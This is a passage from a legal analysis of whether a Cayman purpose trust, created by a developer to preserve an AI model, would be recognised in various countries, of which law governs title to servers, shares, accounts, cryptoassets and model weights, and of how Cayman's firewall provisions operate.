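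### Germany

German tax courts have accepted foreign trusts more readily than Klette and Schüttpelz's account of the civil law suggests. The most useful case concerns a woman living in Germany who died in 2005. Her two sons set up a trust under Guernsey law in 1997, and she then funded it. The beneficiaries were the mother, the sons, their descendants and the International Red Cross. The trust held assets in Switzerland through two British Virgin Islands companies. One son told the tax office about the trust in 2015, and the office taxed him on half of the fund as part of his inheritance.

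He lost at first, but the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, sent the case back (*BFH, Urt. vom 25.06.2021*, 2021, in IPRspr, a collection of German decisions on private international law). The lower court had interpreted the trust deed without considering Guernsey law. The Federal Fiscal Court held that German judges must find out what the foreign law provides and how foreign courts apply it in practice, then apply it the same way.

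It also explained that the assets of a foreign trust still belong to the settlor if the settlor has kept so much control that the trustee cannot freely dispose of them. Signs of such control include a power to decide how the trustee invests or spends the money, a right to demand it back, and a right to give the trustee binding instructions. The law governing the trust determines whether the settlor has validly kept such powers. A developer that wants the AI trust to survive in Germany should keep none of them.

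The lower court then obtained an expert opinion and ruled for the son in October 2024. IPRspr's *FG Schleswig-Holsteinisches, Urt. vom 10.10.2024* (2024) sets out the different ways in which German scholars choose the law for a trust:

- If a trust resembles a company, the law of the place where people actually run it usually applies, at least when that place is outside Europe.
- If it resembles a foundation, the rules on foundations apply.
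- If it resembles a contract, which the expert thought was probably the prevailing view, the law chosen in the deed applies.

These labels only help the court to choose a law. Once the court has chosen Guernsey law, the trust remains a Guernsey trust and does not become a German contract or foundation. The court did not have to decide which view was right, because the chosen law and the place of administration both led to Guernsey. It held that the trust was valid and not a sham, and that the tax office had not shown the family kept too much control.

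The expert also considered Swiss law, because a Zurich company had replaced the original Guernsey trustee in 2012. Swiss law helps answer a question that Thévenoz's proposal on Article 13 left open. Article 149c of Switzerland's Private International Law Act, as quoted in the judgment, applies the law selected by the Convention even where Article 13 would free Switzerland from its duty to recognise the trust. The trust's many links to Germany should therefore matter much less in a Zurich court than under Article 13 alone.

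The AI trust might not fare as well as the Guernsey family. If a German court followed the contract view, Cayman law would apply because the deed chooses it. If it followed the company view, the court would ask where people actually run the trust. That would point to Cayman if the Cayman trust company makes its own decisions, but to California if it takes instructions from San Francisco, and the 21-year limit might then apply. If managers in Frankfurt made all the important decisions about the servers and the model, the new owners could argue that the trust is run from Germany and must satisfy German law, which it cannot do.

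Public policy is a smaller risk. The court held that Germany should, as an exception, refuse to recognise a trust whose main purpose was tax evasion, but that choosing Guernsey law is not enough to prove such a purpose. The AI trust was set up to keep a promise, so the exception should not apply to it.

These tax decisions concern who owned the fund when someone died. They do not decide whether a trust can protect a machine in a German data centre from the trustee's creditors. That question did not arise for the Guernsey trust because its assets were in Switzerland and held through companies. The trust also had family beneficiaries.

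If the servers were held under German fiduciary law instead, the protection would be weak. In an ordinary *Treuhand*, the fiduciary becomes full owner under a contract. According to HCCH's survey, this falls short of a trust because the assets form a separate fund only while the fiduciary keeps them apart, and because a sale in breach of the fiduciary's duties is still effective. The survey also notes that if the fiduciary becomes insolvent, the settlor can recover only assets that came directly from the settlor and that the fiduciary kept separate.

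This last condition would be a serious problem for an AI trust, because servers wear out. A machine that the trustee bought in 2031 with the trust's money did not come directly from the developer, so the trustee's creditors could claim it. The right to recover even the original machines belongs to the settlor, which the new owners control, and the enforcer could not stop them from collecting the servers.

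Klette and Schüttpelz add that a trust cannot appear in Germany's land register or commercial register. This does not affect the servers, which are movable property. But if the trustee bought the data centre, the land register would show the trust company as an ordinary owner, and a buyer or lender who checked it would see no mention of the trust.

### France

French courts have given effect to foreign trusts for decades, usually by comparing them with something in French law. In a 20 February 1996 decision cited by Bougartchev and Haeri, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, treated an American trust as an indirect gift that took effect when the settlor died. It reached a similar result in a later tax case about another American trust. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Trust and transfer without consideration tax*, the settlor had irrevocably given up title to the property,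 and the beneficiaries acquired it when her death ended the trust, so the court dated the gift from her death, not from the trust's creation.

This method works well for families because somebody eventually receives the property. It is hard to see how it applies to the AI trust, because the developer is a company and will not die, and nobody is due to receive the assets at the end unless the deed names a final recipient. If the deed names an AI safety charity, for example, a French judge might treat the whole arrangement as a delayed gift to the charity, which could then have a better claim in France than the model's enforcer.

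The new owners would find it hard to argue that trusts as such offend French public policy. In a tax-fraud prosecution over family trusts, a French criminal court noted that a trust the settlor can revoke seems to conflict with the Civil Code's ban on revocable gifts. But the court felt it could not hold that passing on wealth through a trust was contrary to public policy, because a long line of cases had accepted the practice. The AI trust is irrevocable, so it does not raise the apparent conflict with the ban.

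French legislation was slower than the courts to recognize trusts. According to Bougartchev and Haeri, it first did so formally in a 2011 law on how to tax them. The law's definition covers foreign trusts set up for beneficiaries or to achieve a specified objective, and the AI trust fits the second description well. The trustee could cite the definition to show that French law acknowledges that such trusts exist, but a tax definition does not make them valid or protect their assets from creditors.

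France's own *fiducie* would be a poor substitute. It needs a beneficiary, and Article 2013 of the Civil Code makes it void if the settlor uses it to make a gift to that beneficiary. The rule is a matter of public policy, but it targets domestic arrangements that get around French inheritance law, which a company's trust for a model does not do.

A French court would probably accept that Cayman law governs the trustee's duties, and would hesitate to return the assets to a developer that had knowingly given them away. It is much less likely to stop the trustee's creditors from seizing servers in France. The decisions that treat trusts as gifts mainly settle when property passed and who received it.

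### China and Japan

Article 17 of China's 2010 law on foreign-related civil relations lets the parties to a trust choose its governing law by agreement. If they have not chosen, the court applies the law of the place where the trust property is located or where the trust relationship arose. The developer and the Cayman trust company agreed on Cayman law in the deed, so a Chinese judge should start from Cayman law. The same statute lets the judge apply Chinese law instead if the foreign law would harm China's public interest, and Chinese mandatory rules apply in any event.

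A private trust for an AI model would almost certainly fail under China's Trust Law, so the choice of Cayman law is essential. The statute defines a trust as serving a beneficiary "or for any intended purposes", in the official translation that HCCH quotes, but Article 11 makes a trust void if nobody can determine who the beneficiaries are. The statute's separate rules for trusts without fixed beneficiaries are about public welfare.

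Chinese law is also unclear about who owns trust property. Under the definition, the settlor "entrusts" property rights to the trustee, and the scholar D. Clarry thinks this wording supports the view that the settlor remains the owner. If a Chinese court applied that view to a foreign trust, the new owners would have a strong claim to any servers in China. The court should not apply it where Cayman law governs, because the developer transferred title outright.

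Japan does allow private purpose trusts. Article 2 of its Trust Act defines a trust by its purpose and requires only that the purpose not be exclusively to promote the trustee's own interests. Articles 258 to 261 and the Act's supplementary provisions then set special rules for trusts without beneficiaries:

- The settlor must create the trust by contract or by will, and cannot simply declare itself trustee.
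- The trust may last no longer than 20 years.
- If the settlor creates it by contract, the settlor has the power to supervise the trustee.
- Unless the purpose is in the public interest, only a corporation with adequate finances and staff may be trustee.

The AI trust would satisfy the first condition, and a substantial trust company could satisfy the last. The other two conditions would endanger the trust. If it were signed on 1 January 2027, it would have to end by 1 January 2047, a year earlier than in California. The power to supervise the trustee would also belong to the developer, and so to the new owners, which the developer wanted to avoid by appointing an independent enforcer.

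These Japanese rules should not matter if Cayman law governs the trust, but Japan has no specific choice-of-law rule for trusts. Scholars commonly apply the general rule for legal acts, which respects the parties' choice of law. Japan's 20-year limit would then apply only if a court treated it as a matter of public policy. That seems unlikely in the trust's first 20 years, since Japanese law allows a purpose trust to last that long.

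### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain

Saudi Arabia is the hardest country in the example in which to enforce the trust. It has no general trust statute, and its courts usually apply Saudi law even when the parties have chosen foreign law. The choice of Cayman law may therefore have little effect in a dispute over the US$15 million of shares. A Saudi court would probably treat whoever appears on the company's share register as the owner, and the common-law courts in *Akers v Samba* worked from a similar view of Saudi law. The registered owner should be the Cayman trust company, so the new owners would not win automatically, but the enforcer would be unlikely to stop the trust company from selling the shares.

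The nearest traditional institution is the *waqf*, an Islamic endowment in which an owner dedicates property so that its income can support a cause or a family. It would not help the model because, as HCCH's Note explains, a waqf must have a charitable or pious purpose, and a government authority almost always administers it. Countries also disagree about who owns the property. Egypt leaves ownership with the founder, Jordan considers that nobody can own the property any longer, and Oman and Qatar treat the waqf as a legal person. A judge who compared the AI trust to a waqf might therefore reach any of several answers about ownership, but would probably object to the trust's purpose first.

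The United Arab Emirates adopted the current version of its federal trust law in 2023. The statute defines the trust as a "legal person" that owns the trust property. This ought to put the trust outside the Convention, because HCCH's Note excludes institutions that own assets as legal persons. HCCH's survey nevertheless marks the Emirati trust "Yes", relying on an article by the barrister David Russell, who argued that the Arabic term does not mean a corporate body in the English sense.

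That answer looks open to challenge because, according to the same survey, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held in December 2024 that a Liechtenstein business trust fell outside the Convention because it had legal personality. A developer that chose an Emirati trust instead of a Cayman one could face the same objection over its Zurich account. The definitions in the Emirati federal law also leave unclear whether a private purpose trust needs a beneficiary.

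Unlike the rest of the country, the two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own civil and commercial laws and their own English-language courts. The DIFC's 2018 Trust Law allows non-charitable purpose trusts with an enforcer, so a judge there would find the AI trust familiar. The ADGM applies English common law directly, alongside its own regulations. A trustee would need to check whether those regulations remove the beneficiary principle, because otherwise the rule in *Re Endacott* against most non-charitable purpose trusts would apply there too.

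The free zones help only with assets and disputes within their jurisdiction. If a developer had a bank account in the DIFC and servers in an ordinary Dubai business park, the account would be relatively safe, but the servers would be under federal law and the ordinary courts.

Bahrain would probably be the easiest of these countries in which to get the AI trust recognized. Its decree refers to "the proper law of the Trust" (its governing law), which suggests that this law can be foreign. Because Bahrain itself allows trusts for non-charitable purposes, a judge would have no reason to treat the absence of a beneficiary as a defect.

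### How each country would probably treat the AI trust

The last column applies if the trustee directly holds some of the trust's assets in the country and the developer has kept no control over them.

| Country | Own private purpose trust? | Rule for foreign trusts | Likely treatment of the AI trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | No | Settlor's choice, unless all other significant links are to a country without trusts | Recognised |
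| Quebec | Yes, and it can be perpetual | Settlor's choice, then closest connection | Recognised |
| Czech Republic | Limited; it must generally serve a person or a person's memory | Settlor's choice, if the trust has the basic features of a Czech one | Probably recognised |
| Romania | No; the *fiducia* needs a beneficiary | Settlor's choice, under rules written for the *fiducia* | Uncertain |
| Germany | No | No statute; chosen law or place of administration | Probably valid under Cayman law, but with weak protection from the trustee's creditors |
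| France | No; the *fiducie* needs a beneficiary | Case law that compares the trust with French institutions | Probably not void, but its effects are uncertain without a recipient |
| China | No, except for public welfare | Parties' choice, subject to public interest and mandatory rules | Probably valid under Cayman law; protection of local assets uncertain |
| Japan | Yes, for up to 20 years | No specific rule; probably the parties' choice | Probably recognised, with some doubt after year 20 |
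| Saudi Arabia | No | Courts usually apply Saudi law | Trustee probably treated as full owner |
| United Arab Emirates, outside the free zones | Unclear | Ordinary federal rules | Uncertain |
| DIFC | Yes, with an enforcer | Its own trust law | Probably recognised |
| ADGM | Depends on its own regulations | English common law, with local changes | Probably recognised, if the beneficiary principle is no obstacle |
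| Bahrain | Yes | The decree refers to the trust's governing law | Probably recognised |

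## Which law governs title to each asset

Cayman law, which the deed chooses, determines what the trustee must do with the AI trust's US$15 million of Saudi shares. If the trustee transfers those shares in breach of trust, Saudi law determines who owns them afterwards, because the shares are located in Saudi Arabia. The UK Supreme Court's *Akers & Ors v Samba Financial Group* (2017), which also concerned a Cayman trust of Saudi shares, is the leading English case on how a trust's governing law interacts with the law of an asset's location.

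### *Akers v Samba*

Maan Al-Sanea, a Saudi citizen, was the registered owner of shares worth about US$318 million in five Saudi banks. In six transactions between 2002 and 2008, he agreed to hold them on trust for Saad Investments, a Cayman company with which he was closely involved. According to the first two agreements, he would keep legal title to comply with legal requirements in Saudi Arabia. In the other four, he simply declared himself trustee.

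Saad's winding-up began in Cayman with a petition on 30 July 2009. On 16 September 2009, Al-Sanea transferred all the shares to Samba, one of the five banks, to pay off his own debts to it. Saad's liquidators sued Samba in London under section 127 of the Insolvency Act 1986, which voids any disposition of a company's property made after its winding-up has begun, unless the court orders otherwise. Samba replied that Saad had never had an interest in the shares, because Saudi law does not recognise a beneficiary's equitable ownership. No trial had taken place, so the judges worked from assumed facts.

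Lord Mance, with whom the other four judges agreed, rejected Samba's argument. He held that a trust can exist, and an English court can enforce it, even if the assets are in a country whose law does not recognise trusts in any form. English courts enforce a trust by giving orders to the trustee, so the local law does not need to recognise the trust.

He relied partly on *Lightning v Lightning Electrical Contractors* (1998), in which a man paid for land in Scotland that an English company bought in its own name. Scots law gave the man no equitable interest in the land, but the Court of Appeal still declared that the company held it on trust for him. Lord Justice Millett thought any other answer would be bizarre, because an agent who was free to choose where to buy property could then also choose the legal consequences. The AI trust's trustee will be free to choose where to buy each replacement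 server.

Al-Sanea therefore could not treat the shares as his own merely because Saudi law had no trusts. If he had gone bankrupt in Cayman or the United Kingdom, his creditors could not have claimed them either. The AI trust should have the same protection if its trust company fails in Cayman, although a Saudi court might still let creditors seize the shares.

This protection may end when the trustee transfers the asset to someone else. Lord Mance took that point from *Macmillan v Bishopsgate*, which concerned 10.6 million shares in Berlitz, a New York company. As *Choice of Law Rule for Priority Disputes in Relation to Shares* explains, Bishopsgate Investment Trust held the shares on trust for Macmillan. Companies controlled by the newspaper owner Robert Maxwell were involved in later transactions that left several lenders holding the shares as security. Macmillan sued to get the shares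 back and lost, according to the Court of Appeal's *MCC Proceeds Inc v. Lehman Brothers International (Europe)* (1997).

On appeal in 1995, the judges held that the law of the place where shares are situated decides who has title to them. The Independent's *Case Summaries* (1995) adds that this is usually where the company was incorporated. New York law let lenders who had given value without notice of the trust take the shares free of it, so the English court had to accept that result. The trust had existed until then, but Macmillan could no longer enforce it against the lenders.

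The same distinction defeated the claim under section 127. Al-Sanea transferred his legal title to Samba, but not Saad's rights under the trust. Those rights either survived the transfer or ended because Saudi law gave Samba a clean title. Lord Mance concluded that neither result was a "disposition" of Saad's property. Lord Neuberger agreed, though he accepted that the word could sometimes cover the destruction of a right.

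The UK Supreme Court also considered the Convention. Lord Mance held that Article 4 does not exclude a trust merely because its assets are in a country that does not recognise equitable ownership. He left open how much further the exclusion goes. In his view, the exception for third parties at the end of Article 11 would on its face refer the question of Samba's title to Saudi law, so the Convention gives much the same result as the common law.

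### Why Samba could keep shares it knew were trust property

The liquidators then tried a different claim, knowing receipt. It normally applies when somebody receives trust property and learns, before passing it on, that the trustee transferred it in breach of trust. The recipient must look after the property and return it, or pay compensation if it has gone. The claim reached the UK Supreme Court in *Byers and others v Saudi National Bank* (2023). By then, Saudi National Bank had taken over Samba's liabilities.

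The trial court barred Samba from contesting most of the liquidators' case because the bank had failed to disclose documents, and the judges assumed that Samba knew about the trust. The liquidators still lost unanimously, because Saudi law had ended Saad's interest when Samba became the registered owner.

Lord Briggs began with the example of an honest buyer who pays for trust property without notice of any breach. The buyer can keep the property even after learning of the breach. If the buyer gives it to a friend who knows about the breach, the friend can keep it too. Knowledge of an earlier breach is therefore not enough to make a recipient liable, because the beneficiary must still have a right in the property when the recipient gets it.

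Lord Briggs saw no reason to treat a clean title under foreign law differently. A bank cannot own the shares outright and also have a duty to return them to someone else. Samba still had the shares when the liquidators added the claim, so ordering it to hand them over would have taken away the ownership that Saudi law had given it.

The liquidators' barrister warned that this would be a money launderer's charter, since a dishonest trustee could send assets through a country without trusts. Lord Briggs answered that victims can still sue anyone who dishonestly helps a trustee break the trust. Such a person is liable for *dishonest assistance* to the same extent as the trustee, even if they received no property. That answer is reasonable for outright fraud, but it helps victims less if the recipient was careless or took aggressive legal advice in good faith.

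Lord Burrows reached the same result by classifying knowing receipt as a wrong against the beneficiary's property. Lord Briggs treated it as an addition to the claim for the property itself, and the other judges did not choose between the two approaches. Gregson and Pilkington (2024), in their paper *Byers v Saudi National Bank*, argue that the approaches could produce different results in future cases and prefer Lord Briggs's.

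Suppose the AI trust's trustee gives the Saudi shares to the developer's new owners as part of a settlement that the deed forbids. If registration gives the new owners a clean title under Saudi law, the enforcer cannot use knowing receipt to get the shares back, even if the new owners had read the deed. The enforcer could still sue the trustee for breach of trust, and the new owners if they acted dishonestly. If the shares returned to the same trustee, the trust would attach to them again, because a trustee cannot escape its duties by selling an asset and buying it back.

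A Cayman court would probably follow *Byers*. Lord Briggs treated Cayman and English law as materially identical on these points, although he was describing a trust with a beneficiary.

### What changes without a beneficiary

Under *Byers*, knowing receipt depends on the claimant's equitable ownership, and nobody has equitable ownership of a purpose trust's assets. A recipient could therefore argue that the claim is never available to such a trust, even for cash that never left Cayman. No case appears to have decided the point.

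The recipient's argument seems too strong, because it would also let someone who knowingly took money from a charitable trust keep it. A charitable trust has no beneficiary in the ordinary sense either. The UK Supreme Court also acknowledged that courts allow knowing receipt claims by companies whose directors have misused company property. Before the misuse, no trust exists and the company is both legal and equitable owner. Courts treat the company as keeping equitable ownership when the directors transfer the property.

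The company cases are an imperfect match because a company is a legal person that can own property, and a purpose is not. For a Cayman trust, the enforcer's statutory power to recover property from third parties should make up for this difference. The power is most simply described as a claim to have the asset held for the trust's purpose. If the recipient has not acquired clean title, the enforcer can ask for the asset to be returned to the fund.

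The enforcer probably cannot turn the lack of a beneficiary into an advantage. It could argue that a Saudi transfer can extinguish only a property right, so its own right, a personal one created by statute, survives. But Lord Briggs's objection, that a clean title is incompatible with a duty to give the asset back, applies whatever the claimant's right is called. Accepting the argument would also put a purpose trust in a better position than a family trust over the same shares, which no legislature seems to have intended.

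The enforcer of the AI trust would ask for the property to go to a trustee, most naturally a replacement, rather than to the enforcer personally. Lord Briggs described the ordinary property claim as one for the property's return to the beneficiary or, where appropriate, to the old trustee or a new one. A replacement trustee could also bring the claim in countries where the enforcer's standing is doubtful.

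A Cayman court can replace the trust company as trustee, but its order does not change a Saudi share register or the name on a Swiss account. The old trustee has to sign whatever transfer each local law requires. If it refuses, the new trustee may be responsible for assets it cannot yet control.

### Servers, shares and accounts

This table gives a starting point for each asset that an AI trust might hold. A court may depart from it for a particular asset or dispute.

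| Asset | Where it is | Law that usually decides title | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Where the machines stand | Law of that place when the transfer happens | The developer never owned them, or the trustee sells them |
| Company shares | Place of incorporation or of the share register | Law of that place | Registration of a new owner ends the trust's rights |
| Securities account | With the bank or broker that keeps it | Often the law named in the account agreement | A lender takes the account as security for someone else's debt |
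| Bank deposit | Usually the branch that keeps the account | Law governing the debt | The bank fails |
| Prepaid computing contract | Usually where the customer can sue the provider | Law governing the contract | The provider fails or refuses a new customer |
| Cryptoassets | Disputed | No settled international rule | Someone with the private key moves them |
| Model weights | Each copy is wherever its storage device is | Local law for the device, and separate rules for secrets and copyright | The trust has a copy but no right to use it |

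German law determines whether the developer transferred title to the US$30 million of servers to the trustee. Equipment suppliers in Germany often keep ownership until the buyer has paid in full, so a developer that bought the servers on credit may not yet have had title to transfer. The lawyers should check the purchase contracts as well as the deed.

German law will also govern a later sale of those machines in Germany, where a buyer may acquire good title even if the trustee sells them in breach of its duties. If the trustee moves them to Virginia and sells them there, Virginia law governs what title the buyer gets. Moving the machines does not normally undo a transfer already completed in Germany.

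Title to company shares depends on the law of the place where the company is incorporated or keeps its share register, not on where a paper certificate is kept. In *Akers* both were in Saudi Arabia, so the UK Supreme Court did not have to choose between them. Some legislatures settle the question by statute. The Privy Council has considered a provision of the British Virgin Islands' Business Companies Act 2004 that the local court understood as fixing the location of a company's shares for questions of title and jurisdiction.

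Al-Sanea kept the shares in his own name because of Saudi legal requirements, and the litigation raised the possibility of a rule against foreigners owning Saudi property. If such a rule applied to the AI trust's data-centre company, the Cayman trust company could not be the registered owner and would need a Saudi nominee to hold the shares for it. As in *Akers*, the nominee could then transfer the shares to a creditor.

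A securities account is different because the investor holds securities through custodians, so the company's register usually does not show the investor's name. Applying the law of each company's home jurisdiction would also mean that many different laws governed title to a US$40 million portfolio held in one account.

The Hague Securities Convention, a separate treaty in force in Switzerland and the United States, avoids this by mainly applying the law that the customer and the bank chose in the account agreement. The bank must have had a suitable office in that country when they made the agreement. New York law could therefore govern some questions of title to an account in Zurich. The trustee should check the account agreement, because the choice of law in a bank's standard form can matter more here than the choice of Cayman law in the deed.

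The main danger for a securities account, as *Macmillan* illustrates, is that someone who controls it can use it as security for a loan unrelated to the trust. A lender without notice of the trust may then have the better claim to the securities. An account in the trust company's name alone appears to hold the company's own assets, so the account name should mention the trust.

Cash in a bank is a debt the bank owes its customer. English law generally places that debt at the branch where the customer has the account. The AI trust's US$15 million in Cayman is therefore in the same country as its trustee and under familiar law, so title is unlikely to cause trouble. But keeping the trust's assets in a separate fund protects them only from the trustee's insolvency. If the bank fails, the trustee has to claim as a creditor, like the bank's other depositors.

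### Prepaid computing

Buying computing time in advance may be cheaper for the trust than owning machines. Suppose the developer pays a cloud provider US$10 million for ten years of computing time and assigns the contract to the trustee. The trustee acquires a promise of service but owns no processors. Whether the developer can assign that promise depends mainly on the contract's terms and governing law, and the provider may have reserved the right to refuse consent.

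A dispute about football tickets, which Lord Mance discussed in *Akers*, shows what can go wrong if the provider becomes insolvent. In 2011, two English partnerships called Ticketus paid Rangers Football Club large sums for season tickets over the next four seasons. When Rangers went into administration, Ticketus argued that it had more than an ordinary contractual claim. Lord Hodge, sitting in Scotland, applied Scots law because the stadium and the future tickets were there. He held that Rangers could not hold the proceeds of the tickets on trust, because neither the tickets nor the proceeds existed yet.

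Computing time in 2035 does not exist yet either. Lord Mance doubted parts of Lord Hodge's reasoning as a matter of English law, so an English judge might be more generous to the customer. But a contract for capacity on any suitable machine seems to give a trustee no property to claim. If the provider failed, the trustee would probably have only a claim for money, and the model would need somewhere else to run. The trustee should therefore sign the contract in its own name and pay for only a short period at a time.

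### Cryptoassets

A developer might put bitcoin in the trust so that the money does not depend on one bank. Bitcoin would count as property in England. Under section 1 of the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a digital thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a physical object nor a claim that its owner enforces by suing someone. DLA Piper's *Conversion and cryptoassets* (2026) describes a High Court judgment confirming that cryptoassets are property but that the tort of conversion, the usual claim for taking another person's goods, does not cover them. The owner still has property and restitution claims.

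Classifying bitcoin as property does not determine which country's law governs it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, stresses in its *Digital assets in private international law FAQs* (2025) that the two questions are distinct areas of work. Copies of the bitcoin ledger are on computers all over the world, and no single computer holds the coins.

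In July 2026 the High Court in London heard argument about whose law governed the recovery of more than 61,000 bitcoins, which the authorities had seized in connection with an investment fraud in China run by Qian Zhimin. According to Caixin's *U.K. Court Weighs Fate of 61,000 Bitcoins Seized in Massive Chinese Fraud* (2026), English law could allow 16,000 victims to claim property rights in the bitcoin itself, which put the enormous rise in its value at stake.

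The court chose Chinese law on 12 October. The investors may now recover at most their original money and interest, according to Caixin's *独家｜英高院裁定钱志敏案比特币追索适用中国法 受害者或与巨额增值无缘* (2026). Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* adds that the ruling improves the United Kingdom's chances of keeping coins worth more than £5 billion. But the court has not decided who owns them, and prosecutors in Tianjin have started their own confiscation case, as EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026) reports.

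British authorities held the bitcoin, but that did not make English law govern the victims' claims. Likewise, keeping a hardware wallet in Cayman may not make Cayman law govern every claim to the coins in it. A claim that the trustee broke the deed raises a separate question.

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that works to harmonise private law, has proposed a more predictable rule in its principles on digital assets. EAPIL's *UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law Adopted* (2023) shows that the court begins with the law expressly specified in the asset itself. If the asset specifies none, the court looks at the system that records it, and then at the issuer's home if there is an issuer. The court stops at the first test that gives an answer, a method HCCH calls a waterfall. Bitcoin specifies no law and has no issuer, so the forum's own rules apply. A token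 whose terms name Cayman law would be governed by that law.

The Principles are recommendations to legislatures, so they bind a court only if its country adopts them. HCCH and UNIDROIT began joint work on the subject in 2023, and participants at a later meeting confirmed that the project should build on this rule, according to UNIDROIT's *Summary Report* (2024).

In *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law* (2025), the Law Commission suggests that courts stop looking for a single governing law when a system is wholly decentralised. A court would instead weigh several factors to reach a just result, including the parties' legitimate expectations and perhaps the terms of the protocol they had joined. This is sensible for a dispute between strangers on a network that belongs to no country, but less useful to a trustee who wants to know, before buying an asset,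 how a court would decide title to it.

The more immediate, practical danger is that anyone with the private key can send the coins away, and no registrar can reverse the transfer. In 2026 an expert panel of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published non-binding guidance on what factual control of a digital asset involves, which Mayer Brown (2026) summarises. For the AI trust, the sensible precaution is to require several people to approve each transfer, so that one dishonest officer cannot empty the wallet.

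### Model weights

The weights have the least certain legal status of all the trust's assets. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary drive. An engineer can copy the file to another country without removing anything from the original machine.

The bitcoin ledger also exists in thousands of copies, but the network treats them as one record, and an owner who sends a coin to somebody else no longer has it. This makes the coin *rivalrous*, meaning that one person's use of it prevents another's. The Law Commission regarded rivalrousness as an important sign that a digital thing can be property. Model weights are generally not rivalrous, because two people with copies can run the same model at the same time.

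The 2025 Act therefore does not settle whether weights are property in England. It removes the objection that a digital thing fits neither traditional category of property, but English courts have traditionally refused to treat information as property. Someone might argue that a single secret, encrypted copy is different because its holder can exclude everybody else. UNIDROIT's idea of control, which requires an exclusive ability to prevent others from taking most of the benefit, gives that argument some support. The argument would be much weaker once a second person had a working copy.

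German law distinguishes more clearly between a drive and the data on it. Section 90 of the German Civil Code limits "things" to physical objects, so the trustee can own a drive in the German data centre but cannot own the numbers stored on it in the same way. If the trustee sells the drive, German property law determines who owns it, and other rules determine whether the buyer may run the model.

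Suppose the trust has one copy in Germany and a backup in Switzerland, while the developer keeps a third copy in California. A rule that applies the law of the asset's location can identify a law for each storage device, but not one law for the weights, because nothing makes one of the three identical files the real model. Calling the German copy the original would not help much, since deleting it would leave the other two unaffected. A thief who copied the Swiss backup would not deprive the trust of it, so a claim like the one in *Byers* fits badly, and the trustee would do better to sue for misuse of confidential information.

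The law of confidence and trade secrets can protect weights while they stay secret, but the protection fades once anyone publishes them. Copyright is doubtful because a training process produces the weights, and many countries protect only works with a human author. Even if copyright exists, each country decides whether to protect the work within its territory. An assignment of "all rights in the weights" may therefore transfer different rights in Germany, Switzerland and California.

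A trust whose purpose is preservation can still work despite these problems. It mainly needs a working copy of the model and permission to keep and run it, whereas a developer that sells access also needs to stop other people from using the weights. Keeping copies in several countries makes ownership harder to define, but it also makes it harder for one court or one hostile owner to destroy the model. However, more copies give thieves more places to attack, which matters a great deal if the model is dangerous.

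If the developer gave the trustee only the servers and was later sold, its new owners could accept that the trustee owned the servers but still argue that running the model would misuse the developer's trade secrets. The deed should transfer the storage devices and give the trustee a written licence to copy, store and run the weights. The developer should not be able to cancel the licence merely because its owners have changed. The licence should also cover successor trustees and replacement machines, since the original drives are unlikely to last as long as the trust.

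## What firewall statutes do

The developer's new owners might sue in Cayman, where the trustee is based, and argue that German law has no trusts or that California limits private purpose trusts to 21 years. They could also ask a Cayman judge to enforce a judgment they had already won in California. Part VII of the Cayman trust statute is a firewall against such challenges, although its drafters had families in mind, not technology companies.

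Cayman passed the first version in 1987. Bedell Cristin's *Trusts foreign element law in the Cayman Islands* explains that trusts had seemed risky for people from countries that do not recognise them or that reserve part of an estate for the heirs. Mondaq's *Firewall and forum clauses* names heirs and divorcing spouses as the main targets. The law is now Part VII of the Trusts Act (2021 Revision), which Collas Crill's *Guide To Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* still cited in November 2025. Several clauses of Part VII do little for a corporate settlor, because a company has no spouse or heirs.

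### Part VII, clause by clause

Section 88 of the Cayman Islands statute (2020 revision) applies Part VII to every trust and every transfer of property into trust, wherever the property is. Part VII therefore covers the servers in Germany as well as the cash in Cayman, although only Cayman courts have to follow it. It also covers purpose trusts, because section 98 applies ordinary trust law to them except where Part VIII provides otherwise.

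Section 89 makes an express choice of Cayman law conclusive. It also treats a deed that only names Cayman as the forum for administering the trust as choosing Cayman law, unless another term contradicts this. The deed may allow a later change of governing law, but a change away from Cayman law takes effect only if the new law would recognise the trust as valid. The trustee could therefore move the AI trust to Jersey law but not to English law, and a hostile trustee could not destroy the trust by choosing a law that makes it void.

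Section 90 is the broadest clause. It requires a Cayman judge to apply only Cayman law to "all questions" about a trust that Cayman law governs, including the settlor's capacity, the trust's validity and the trustee's powers. This applies even if the trustee runs the trust from abroad. If the new owners argued in a Cayman court that the AI trust should end in year 22 because the developer's managers worked in California, they would lose under section 90, since Cayman law has no such time limit.

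Section 91 rules out two specific attacks. Nobody can have a Cayman trust set aside, or make its trustee liable, on the ground that:

- a foreign law prohibits trusts or does not recognise the concept of a trust; or
- the trust defeats rights that a foreign law gives someone as an heir, or because of a personal relationship with the settlor or a beneficiary.

Personal relationships include those with relatives, spouses, former spouses and people who live together. The section also gives no effect to foreign court orders meant to protect these people's rights.

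Some countries give children a claim to a parent's property before the parent dies. A child might therefore argue that the parent never fully owned the property and so could not put it into trust. Section 92 prevents a Cayman court from treating the child's claim as a debt the parent owed, or as affecting ownership of land in Cayman or movable property anywhere.

Under section 93, a Cayman court may not recognise or enforce a foreign judgment to the extent that it is inconsistent with section 91 or 92. The winner also cannot rely on the judgment as an estoppel, which would stop the trustee from contesting again a point it lost abroad. Section 93 does not mention section 90. The Global Legal Post's *Cayman Islands* describes the bar much more broadly than the statute does, as applying to judgments inconsistent with the laws of the Cayman Islands.

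### Where foreign law still applies

Sections 90 and 91 share six exceptions, including those for the settlor's title to the property, transfer formalities and corporate capacity. The exception for formalities covers only foreign rules that apply generally to transfers of the same kind. It would cover German rules on how any owner transfers a machine, but not a special German rule for transfers into trust. It also covers formalities that apply because the owner is a company. If the relevant law requires two officers to sign, the trustee should make sure both have.

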